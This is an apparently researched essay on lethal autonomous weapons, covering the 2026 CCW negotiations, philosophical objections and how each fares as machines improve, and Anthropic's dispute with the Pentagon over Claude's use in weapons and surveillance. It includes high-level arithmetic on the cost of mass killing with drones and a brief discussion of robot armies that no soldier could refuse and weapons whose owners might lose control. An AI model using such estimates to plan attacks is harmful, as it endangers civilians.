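In September 2026, the CCW's expert group held its last session before the review conference. Most delegations supported a non-binding draft text that could have led to negotiations. According to InternetUA's summary of the Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text over about fifteen hours in a meeting closed to cameras and campaigners. Each side brought around ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

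The two governments removed a requirement that autonomous systems work "predictably" and "reliably", a provision on ethical considerations, and a provision for a person to review targets identified by AI before an attack. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the remaining text good enough to start negotiations.

The deletion about reliability is the surprising one, because a government that thought its weapons had become dependable could have accepted the requirement and used it against rivals with worse machines. Governments might have had other reasons to refuse, such as fear of lawsuits or of having to disclose test results. But the deletion fits poorly with the idea that they resisted new rules because the technology already met them.

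The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for human judgement in checking such systems. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but by late September the government had not published one.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Supporters of a treaty had gained ground since 2020. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement, up from more than 100 in 2018. In October 2026 Ireland led a group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, that called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Bot Mutiny, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons*, 2026, based on the Guardian's reporting).

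The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, recorded how the wording weakened as the majority tried to win over Russia and the United States.

| Stage of the conference | Wording under discussion |
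|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
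| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The 2:00 version no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" and "negotiate". The conference adopted the weaker wording just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The work is due to finish by 2028. The legal status of the result is undecided, and any of the convention's 128 members can veto it.

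Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favorably. Campaigners mostly saw it as two more years of delay. Løvold concluded that governments serious about rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW, as they had with landmines.

Majority voting, which Rosert and Sauer had recommended, would probably have produced a mandate to negotiate. But any resulting protocol would not have bound Russia or the United States, since CCW protocols apply only to states that accept them.

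### The arguments against a treaty

Opponents of a treaty appealed mainly to existing law. The United States told other governments that the law of war already provides a framework for these weapons and that it preferred something closer to guidelines. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view, according to Le Poidevin, and a senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States also largely favoured letting each country set its own controls. Russia's delegates reportedly also offered the excuse that they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

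The United States had earlier cited improving technology openly in its case. In a 2018 working paper for the CCW's experts, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it argued that automating parts of targeting could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, the reverse of the campaign's original argument. Accounts of the 2026 talks do not attribute this argument to either government, though much of the bargaining was private.

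Existing law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, so the governments could argue against a new rule without claiming that machines could now recognise civilians. A state can say that a weapon unable to make this distinction is already illegal, and that no new rule is needed for one that can. Campaigners who rest their case on distinction have to explain why existing law is not enough. The demand for human control is harder to dismiss this way, because no treaty yet requires in general terms that a person make the decision to kill.

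## Which objections to autonomous weapons survive a better machine

Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the law of war already protects civilians, so a weapon that obeys it needs no new rule. That argument holds only if breaking the law is the only thing wrong with these weapons. Philosophers and lawyers have tested that assumption by imagining a weapon that obeys the law of war better than soldiers do. Some conclude that armies should use it. Others think using it would still be wrong, or would be dangerous because the weapon worked so well.

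### The case for the better machine

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin gave six reasons to expect that robots could one day behave better in battle than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. It can have better sensors than human eyes and ears, it can combine reports from many sources quickly, and its designers can leave out fear and anger. It can also avoid the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have led the crew of the American warship Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot could watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes.

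Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General. About 10% of the soldiers and marines surveyed said they had mistreated civilians in Iraq, by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Very angry soldiers were about twice as likely as calm ones to report mistreating civilians.

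These figures lower the human baseline, but they are weaker evidence that autonomous weapons would help. Soldiers kick civilians and smash furniture during patrols and house searches, and a weapon that only finds and attacks targets would not take over those patrols and searches. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, similarly denies that such weapons could replace soldiers like for like.

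In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin argued that if robots could obey the law better than soldiers, armies might have a moral duty to use them. He called a ban premature but supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards. He wanted armies to use them only in narrow situations, alongside soldiers.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as he intends. Psychologists have documented for decades that real people fall short of this, especially when frightened or tired. Heller therefore thinks machines will eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. He argues that the law would then oblige armies to use them, because Protocol I requires states to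 take constant care to spare civilians.

Heller also thinks critics exaggerate how much understanding the law requires. An army may attack an enemy soldier in uniform even while he sleeps, so a weapon often needs to recognise a uniform rather than a person's intentions. As evidence that machines can do this, he cites a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer products into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people. AI has improved since then, but accuracy on product photographs is weak evidence of accuracy on a battlefield where people hide, and recognising uniforms does not help identify fighters who wear none.

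Heller compares a machine acting alone with a soldier acting alone. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped found ICRAC, suggests that a machine that recognises civilians well could advise soldiers instead of replacing them. Suppose the machine would wrongly attack 2 of every 100 civilians it examined, and a soldier 6. If they made their mistakes independently and an attack needed both to agree, they would wrongly attack about 1 civilian in 800.

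Smoke or a false report could fool both the machine and the officer who checks its targets. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target, as some Israeli officers said they did in Gaza, may catch few of the machine's errors. A human check also takes time and often needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. Where the check is feasible, though, a duty to spare civilians would favour using the machine with an officer over using the machine alone.

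### Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

The best-known principled argument comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A war is just only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.
3. Therefore it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

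To support premise 2, Sparrow considers everyone who might be blamed. The designers cannot foresee everything a highly autonomous system will do. The commander who sent it would sometimes have to answer for actions he could not control, and nobody can punish the machine.

Sparrow's argument applies to machines that are too independent for their users to control but too limited to take the blame. If a weapon does exactly what its user expects, the user can answer for its actions, as a gunner answers for a shell. A machine that understood blame and could suffer punishment might answer for itself. The objection therefore grows stronger, at least for a while, as machines become more independent, and weaker as they become more predictable.

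Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017) quotes a passage in which Sparrow limits his conclusion to "the foreseeable future". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes that there would be no one to punish, arguing that useful military robots would need to interpret blame.

A weapon that never broke the law would leave no war crimes to answer for. Premise 1 also covers lawful deaths, but a commander can accept responsibility for the kind of lawful killing he sent the weapon to carry out. Most of the objection therefore disappears if the weapon performs as well as Heller expects.

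Leveringhaus thinks the objection that no one is responsible for an autonomous weapon's killings fails even against today's unpredictable machines. A commander who launches one knows that it may do something unexpected and chooses to impose that risk on other people. He can be to blame for taking the risk even if he didn't foresee the particular death, much like a drunk driver who never meant to hit anyone. States can also pay for what their forces do. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot their relatives.

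Sparrow could reply that paying compensation is not the same as accepting blame, and that recklessness is a lesser charge than murder. But his first premise is also open to doubt. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, accept much of his approach to just war but deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

Soldiers often escape blame as well. In the survey Arkin cites, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. This weakens the practical worry that machines would end a working system of accountability, but it does not refute Sparrow, who requires only that someone could fairly be blamed.

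### Whether killing by machine is disrespectful

Christof Heyns, who raised the argument from dignity at the UN in 2013, later wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" could not do justice to a decision to kill. He thought this held even if the machine was more accurate than people. His argument depends on the assumptions that whoever decides to take a life must grasp how serious that is, and that a machine cannot. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, though a machine that came to grasp what killing means might. Heyns could still object that such a machine was not mortal, but it is less clear why that should matter.

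Asaro's argument relies less on what machines lack. He compares killing with passing judgement in court. He thinks a defendant would have a right to have a human consider the case even if software made fewer mistakes than judges, and that, in the same way, only a person who has considered a killing may authorise it. Asaro also claims that human judgement exceeds that of any computer. That may stop being true, but his main argument is about who has the authority to decide, and a better machine would not change that.

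But soldiers in war rarely get anything like a hearing. An army may bomb a barracks without anyone considering each person inside. Asaro can answer that a person at least considered the attack, but a defendant in court gets much more than that.

Sparrow argued in a 2016 article that even if an officer does the killing and the robot is only a tool, the choice of that tool can express contempt. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, yet nearly everyone thinks it is wrong because of the attitude it shows. Convention partly determines which acts show contempt, and Sparrow points to surveys in which many people object to robots that kill.

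Better machines would not directly weaken this objection, but a change in public opinion could. If people got used to robots on the battlefield, sending one to kill might no longer seem contemptuous. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes his case weaker than critics of the weapons might like. In a reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016), other philosophers argued that the difference he sees between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

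On some accounts of dignity, whether a weapon respects it depends entirely on what the weapon can do. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, a weapon shows basic respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would. It must attack only when militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from civilians, never target civilians, and minimise accidental harm to them. The imagined weapon meets these conditions by definition, so a campaigner who appeals to dignity needs to explain which account of it they mean.

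Heller replies that modern armies already kill people they never see as individuals. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the people below, and many drone strikes have targeted groups of unidentified men because of how they behaved. He also doubts that victims would prefer a human killer. Someone under shellfire cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the target, and a machine would at least not kill out of racial hatred.

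Heller concedes that he cannot refute someone who thinks avoiding dehumanisation matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths, but he expects most people to choose fewer deaths. Sparrow himself acknowledges that the case for autonomous weapons would be strong if they killed fewer non-combatants than soldiers do, though he does not think doing better than soldiers is enough. An army could not excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten enemy fighters by showing that other armies usually kill three.

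### Whether the machine needs the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules cannot exercise it. They also argued that a machine could not act for the right reasons even if it always did the right thing. They imagined a soldier who obeys the law of war but enlisted because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members. It seems wrong to send him if a better-motivated soldier is available, even though both would behave the same way.

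The claim that moral judgement cannot be turned into rules was a stronger objection when programmers had to write a machine's instructions by hand. AI systems now learn much of what they do from examples, so nobody has to turn moral judgement into rules before a machine can imitate it. Whether the imitation is good enough depends on the machine's capability.

The claim about reasons does not depend on how well a machine performs. It would stop holding only if machines came to have reasons of their own. If having reasons requires consciousness, as the three philosophers suggest, good behaviour would not prove that a machine was conscious.

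Heller replies that a weapon applies targeting rules that people gave it and does not decide anything itself, so the reasons that count are those people's. Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, adds that soldiers do not reason about each killing either. He served in a field artillery unit and describes soldiers memorising rules of engagement that work much like an algorithm.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's argument about responsibility. They share a weakness, which is that they apply only to a machine that takes the decision away from people without being able to make it properly. If the machine is only a tool, its lack of reasons is no more troubling than a torpedo's, and if it is a moral agent, it may have reasons and be open to blame.

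Purves and his colleagues accept that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh their objection. So although the objection does not depend on capability, a better machine could make it matter less to the final decision.

### What artillery and mines already do

Armies already use weapons that kill without judgement, which is a challenge for most of the principled arguments against autonomous ones. The ICRC has tried to explain how autonomous weapons differ. Someone who fires an ordinary weapon can intend to hit a particular vehicle on a particular corner now, while someone who launches an autonomous weapon intends it to hit any vehicle of a certain kind, somewhere within a given area, in the next few hours.

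Heller answers by citing weapons and tactics that few people have objected to. Since the early 1960s, helicopters have been able to drop the Mark 46, a torpedo that searches for any submarine within range. CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine, lay in deep water and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine it identified by sound. Soldiers on land fire barrages of shells into an area without aiming at anyone in particular.

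Machines have long chosen their own targets at sea, but those targets were submarines in places with few civilians, so the naval examples do not show that people have accepted machines that hunt human beings on land.

Artillery is a better comparison because it kills people. Bogosian describes how an observer asks for fire, a separate team checks the coordinates for friendly troops and likely civilian harm, and gun crews shoot. Nobody weighs the morality of each death, but each of these people can stop the attack, and the shells land soon after they decide. An autonomous weapon might search for hours, and a school bus could enter the area after the last human decision. A machine that reliably recognised school buses would resolve the concern about the bus, but the objection that no person chose the victim would remain.

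The comparison with mines poses a problem for both sides. A mine kills someone its user never identified, perhaps years later, which makes the autonomous weapon look less new. But more than 160 states have banned anti-personnel mines. Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that states banned mines because they kill indiscriminately, which the imagined weapon would not do. The mine treaty still allows a charge that a soldier sets off while watching the target, so opponents can argue that a human decision makes a legal difference.

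Leveringhaus thinks dignity cannot distinguish autonomous weapons from artillery. Either both violate dignity, which is an argument for pacifism, or neither does. He thinks the difference is that soldiers can relent. They have often declined to fire, out of pity or reluctance, even with orders and a lawful target, but once a fully autonomous weapon is deployed, nobody can make that choice.

Arkin treats the same reluctance as a military problem and a failure of training, whereas Leveringhaus thinks it is worth keeping. Arkin cites a study of the Second World War in which only 15% of the American infantrymen interviewed had fired at the enemy, a figure that historians dispute.

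Even a perfectly accurate weapon would not take pity on anyone, so greater accuracy does not answer this objection. But enemy soldiers have no right to be spared, so Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of mercy. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons.

### A weapon too good to need to kill

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood uses the claimed advantages of autonomous weapons to argue against making them lethal. He grants his opponents a robot that aims better than any person, never panics and can take risks to be sure of its target. With no life of its own to protect, such a robot could often disable an enemy without killing him, even when a soldier under fire might not have time to. Wood concludes that making the robot lethal would break the rule against unnecessary suffering, and that armies should build non-lethal versions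 instead.

This argument depends on the robot's competence. If the robot shot badly, the army could say that it had to kill because it could not reliably wound, but that excuse would weaken as the robot's aim improved.

Heller reads the law as letting an army attack a uniformed enemy anywhere, at any time and with any amount of force, so it would not require a robot to disable soldiers rather than kill them. Shooting to disable is also unreliable, because a bullet in the leg can kill and many wounded soldiers return to duty within weeks. Wood's case is strongest where the robot's side can capture the people it disables.

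### What a good weapon makes possible

The imagined weapon can obey the law of war, but its owner decides whether it does, because a government that can install software to protect civilians can also remove it. Arkin lists motives that have led people to kill civilians, including genocide, punishment and revenge, and notes that AI has none of them. But genocide and collective punishment are often government policies, and a weapon with no motives of its own could carry them out.

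The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, has warned that autonomous weapons could make mass killing cheap. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* gives a rough estimate of the cost. A small armed drone might cost $100 in mass production. If half of the drones failed and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. The institute thinks that many drones could fit in one shipping container, though each would have only about a third of a litre of space.

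Better technology makes mass killing with autonomous weapons cheaper and more selective. Raising the drones' success rate from 50% to 100% would halve the cost per death. Campaigners long complained that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, but a machine that sorts people well could also sort them by ethnic group, language or clothing. An attacker could use it to carry out a more selective massacre than a bomb would allow, and then occupy the undamaged buildings.

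In the discussion under Bogosian's essay, one commenter replies to this worry that a bullet already costs only 25 cents. Another answers that the main cost of shooting people is labour, which autonomous weapons would reduce. A better reply is that defenders would have drones too, and could use them to find the factories. That may work against a small group, but it would do little for a minority whose own government was attacking it.

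Heller considers the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons to be that they would make it easier for governments to go to war. Governments hesitate partly because their soldiers will die, and replacing soldiers with machines would remove some of that hesitation. He thinks critics even understate the problem, because civilian deaths also restrain governments, and weapons would cause fewer of them as they become more precise.

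Improvement also makes each war less deadly, so total deaths could rise or fall. Suppose a typical war kills 10,000 soldiers and 10,000 civilians. If machines replaced the soldiers on both sides and nothing else changed, wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. If the machines also halved civilian deaths, wars would have to become more than four times as frequent, though civilian deaths alone would rise once wars became more than twice as frequent. If only one side had the machines, the other side's soldiers would still die, and a smaller increase in frequency would cancel the reduction in deaths.

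Nobody knows how much more often governments would fight if they had autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022) argues that forecasts of more frequent war are too uncertain to support an objection from just war theory, although it does not dismiss the fear itself. Leveringhaus adds that some of the extra wars might be just. He worries more that a stealthy weapon would suit small, secret attacks that escape public scrutiny.

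The objection also applies to much more than autonomous weapons. As Bogosian points out, remotely operated vehicles and body armour save soldiers' lives too, and few people would ban body armour to discourage war. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave governments with other ways to fight at little risk to their troops.

The Future of Life Institute also worries that opposing machines could escalate a crisis faster than people could stop them. A nuclear war might kill a billion people or more, so raising the chance of one by 1 in 20,000 would offset saving 50,000 soldiers. Bogosian replies that a destroyed machine gives a government less reason for revenge than dead soldiers do. It is not clear which effect would be larger.

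Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. One commenter under Bogosian's essay imagines a defeated president who will not leave office. Human guards would escort him out, but a robot army might escort out the guards. As machines take over more military work, a ruler has fewer people to persuade. (Automated mass surveillance could likewise replace thousands of human watchers.)

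Designers could let weapons refuse unlawful orders, but then the owners might lose control of them. Bogosian expects people to demand a decent moral compass from machines intelligent enough to run an army. Another commenter answers that many narrow systems could run an army together without any of them having a moral compass. Human soldiers are not a dependable safeguard either, since obedient ones have carried out many massacres, but a coup can fail because some soldiers refuse to take part.

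Better and cheaper weapons would also be easier for armed groups to obtain and use. The institute notes that small drones are hard to detect and safer to transport than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Bogosian doubts that wider access would shift the balance of power, because governments can use the same technology against the groups. A treaty would not bind militias, as their use of improvised mines shows, but it could limit the mass production that makes the weapons cheap.

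### How each objection changes as machines improve

| Objection | Effect of a better machine |
|---|---|
| It breaks the law of war more often than soldiers do | Weakens, and fails once the machine does better than soldiers |
| Nobody can fairly be blamed (Sparrow) | Strengthens if the machine becomes more independent; weakens if it becomes more predictable or can take the blame itself |
| It cannot grasp the seriousness of killing (Heyns) | Unaffected by accuracy; weakens if machines gain moral understanding |
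| Only a person may authorise a killing (Asaro) | None |
| Sending a machine to kill shows contempt (Sparrow) | None directly; depends on public attitudes |
| Moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules (Purves and colleagues) | Weakens as machines learn from examples |
| It cannot act for the right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | Unaffected by performance, but saved lives may outweigh it |
| Nobody can relent after launch (Leveringhaus) | Unaffected by accuracy, but saved lives may outweigh it |
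| It has no need to kill (Wood) | Strengthens as aim improves |
| It makes mass killing cheap and selective | Strengthens |
| It makes war easier to start | The temptation grows, but each war may kill fewer people |
| It removes soldiers who could refuse orders | Strengthens as machines replace more people, unless they can refuse too |
| It spreads to armed groups | Strengthens as the weapons get cheaper and easier to use, though defences may improve too |

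## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the US military use them in fully autonomous weapons, mainly because the models were not yet reliable enough. It also refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but in that case it feared that AI would be very good at the task.

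### From contract terms to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms always excluded "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

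In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, including the one on autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was the Pentagon's negotiator, tested that limit with scenarios such as a laser defending a sleeping base against a drone swarm and a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic offered exceptions for both but wanted a phone call each time the military needed the missile exception. Anthropic called this account "patently false". Michael concluded that exceptions could not work, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for in the next 20 years. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes an email in which he called Anthropic's position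 "just not workable".

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

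Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal. Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March.

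The first law, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a military system. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled provisionally for Anthropic in March, then ruled for it on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

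The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to stop it from working. Only the federal appeals court in Washington could hear that challenge, and on 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could not alter a model it had already delivered, but it shaped each new version, and the military could not keep using old ones forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had not meant the law for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions its customer dislikes.

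Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Pentagon's chief technology officer had already confirmed in September that 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

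The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk and why the government had acted, but neither ruling settled whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

### What Amodei said about reliability

Amodei explained his refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), writing that today "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But he thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

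This argument is capability-contingent, and the research Anthropic offered would help make it obsolete. A reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic would supply autonomous weapons once they worked well enough. A speaker on Science Friday made this point in response to people praising the company for standing its ground.

Amodei also raised an objection that better models would not remove. In an interview broadcast by WBUR (2026), he first described an unsolved "basic unpredictability" in AI, then raised a separate concern about the oversight of a large army of drones or robots with no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot. This resembles the argument that robot armies would remove soldiers who might refuse orders, an argument that grows stronger as the robots improve. But in his written statement he said only that the weapons needed "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". That wording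 makes this objection temporary too, although lawmakers and commanders would have to do much of the work to meet it.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely, but not entirely, about what Claude could not yet do. In January, Amodei privately told Michael that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the military. In the lawsuit, the company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

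The February statement did not say how reliable a weapon would have to be, or who would decide that it was reliable enough.

### Surveillance that works

Amodei's objection to surveillance was that AI would be good at it. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told CBS that this kind of surveillance was not illegal but "just never useful before the era of AI".

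Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst needs one working day to turn purchased records into a profile of one person. Profiling 250 million adults would then take about a million analysts a year. If an AI system could produce each profile for a dollar, the whole job would cost $250 million. The labour required long protected Americans from this kind of surveillance, so Congress had little reason to forbid it, but cheaper and more accurate AI removes that protection.

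One of Anthropic's complaints about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, did depend on errors. Better engineering could fix those. Resolving the main objection would require a change in the law, such as a rule that agencies must get a warrant before buying the records. In an earlier interview, quoted by Reason (2026), Amodei warned that AI could "make a mockery of the Fourth Amendment", which restricts government searches.

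Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Michael said such surveillance was not the Pentagon's business, but he also complained that Anthropic wanted to stop the military from collecting public information in bulk, when AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet. Parnell and Amodei may have been talking about different things, because buying records in bulk can be legal even if other kinds of mass surveillance are not. Officials did not argue that AI would be bad at surveillance or that its mistakes would soon disappear.

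### How officials answered the claim about reliability

Michael argued that the government, not technology companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI, according to a person familiar with the talks cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon and other agencies already had their own restrictions, policies and safety tests. In effect, he was arguing that the customer should judge reliability, and that argument has some merit. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. Soldiers also know more than Anthropic does about the conditions in which a weapon would operate.

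Michael also expected the technology to improve. He wanted a supplier that would work with him on autonomy "because someday it'll be real", and said that early versions were already appearing (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). He thought some uses were already low-risk, such as shooting down a missile in space, where there are no bystanders. Amodei's argument allowed for this, because an AI system might be reliable enough for one task and not for another. But the contract would then need a long and changing list of permitted uses, which Michael found unworkable.

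Parnell said the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". This statement is hard to reconcile with Michael's missile defences, unless switching on the system counts as human involvement.

Trump and Hegseth mostly ignored the technical question. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "dictate how our great military fights", and Hegseth said it was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei had written that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but neither this nor his technical argument stopped them from accusing Anthropic of imposing its politics.

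Another episode suggests that the Pentagon cared little what kind of objection Anthropic raised. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners. Lin noted that the government's records did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability or about the operation's legality or morality. Any of these worries could have led Anthropic to cut off the software during an operation, which was what Michael feared.

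The claim about reliability may also have helped the government in court, since a customer can more easily argue that a product is a risk when its supplier says it is unpredictable. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas raised the concern that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both later voted to uphold the designation. But unpredictability is a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic, because its competitors' models are unpredictable too.

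### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI published the terms of its own Pentagon agreement on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two exclusions as Anthropic, and a third for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows the military to use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the military from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

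That clause depends on existing rules, not on what the model can do. It forbids nothing where no rule requires human control. The contract also cites a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems. *Perfectly Transparent* points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Its testing requirement depends on capability, because a weapon that performs well enough to pass the tests satisfies it.

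OpenAI was also confident because its models would run only in data centres, and it said that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This is also an argument from incapacity, but it depends on where the model runs, so a more intelligent model would not weaken it, though a better communications link might. Jamming makes it hard to control a small drone from a distant data centre, but a missile battery connected by a secure cable might not have that problem.

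OpenAI also kept control of its safety software, which it said would let it check for itself that the Pentagon was respecting the limits. On paper, that gives OpenAI more control over how the military uses its models than Anthropic had. Hegseth's objection to a supplier's "veto" therefore does not fully explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and rejected Anthropic's. He may have cared more that the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes.

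The limit on surveillance became firmer within days. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The ban covers almost exactly the purchased records that Amodei had described, and it applies however good the AI becomes. Because it covers only deliberate tracking or monitoring, it could still allow some surveillance, and the Pentagon may have conceded little if Parnell was right that it had no interest in such surveillance. Even so, the Pentagon accepted an explicit limit on surveillance, while the limit on autonomous weapons still depended on other rules.

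OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they later change. The published text gives a date for the testing directive but not for the rules on human control. The difference could matter because Trump ordered an update of the directive in June.

### What became of the claim as models improved

In June Amodei described the limit on weapons differently, as the principle that "a human makes the final decision". He was answering a question in a Bloomberg interview about a missile strike on 28 February that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. He said he did not know what part Claude had played, but that its use had not broken Anthropic's policies (The Next Web, 2026).

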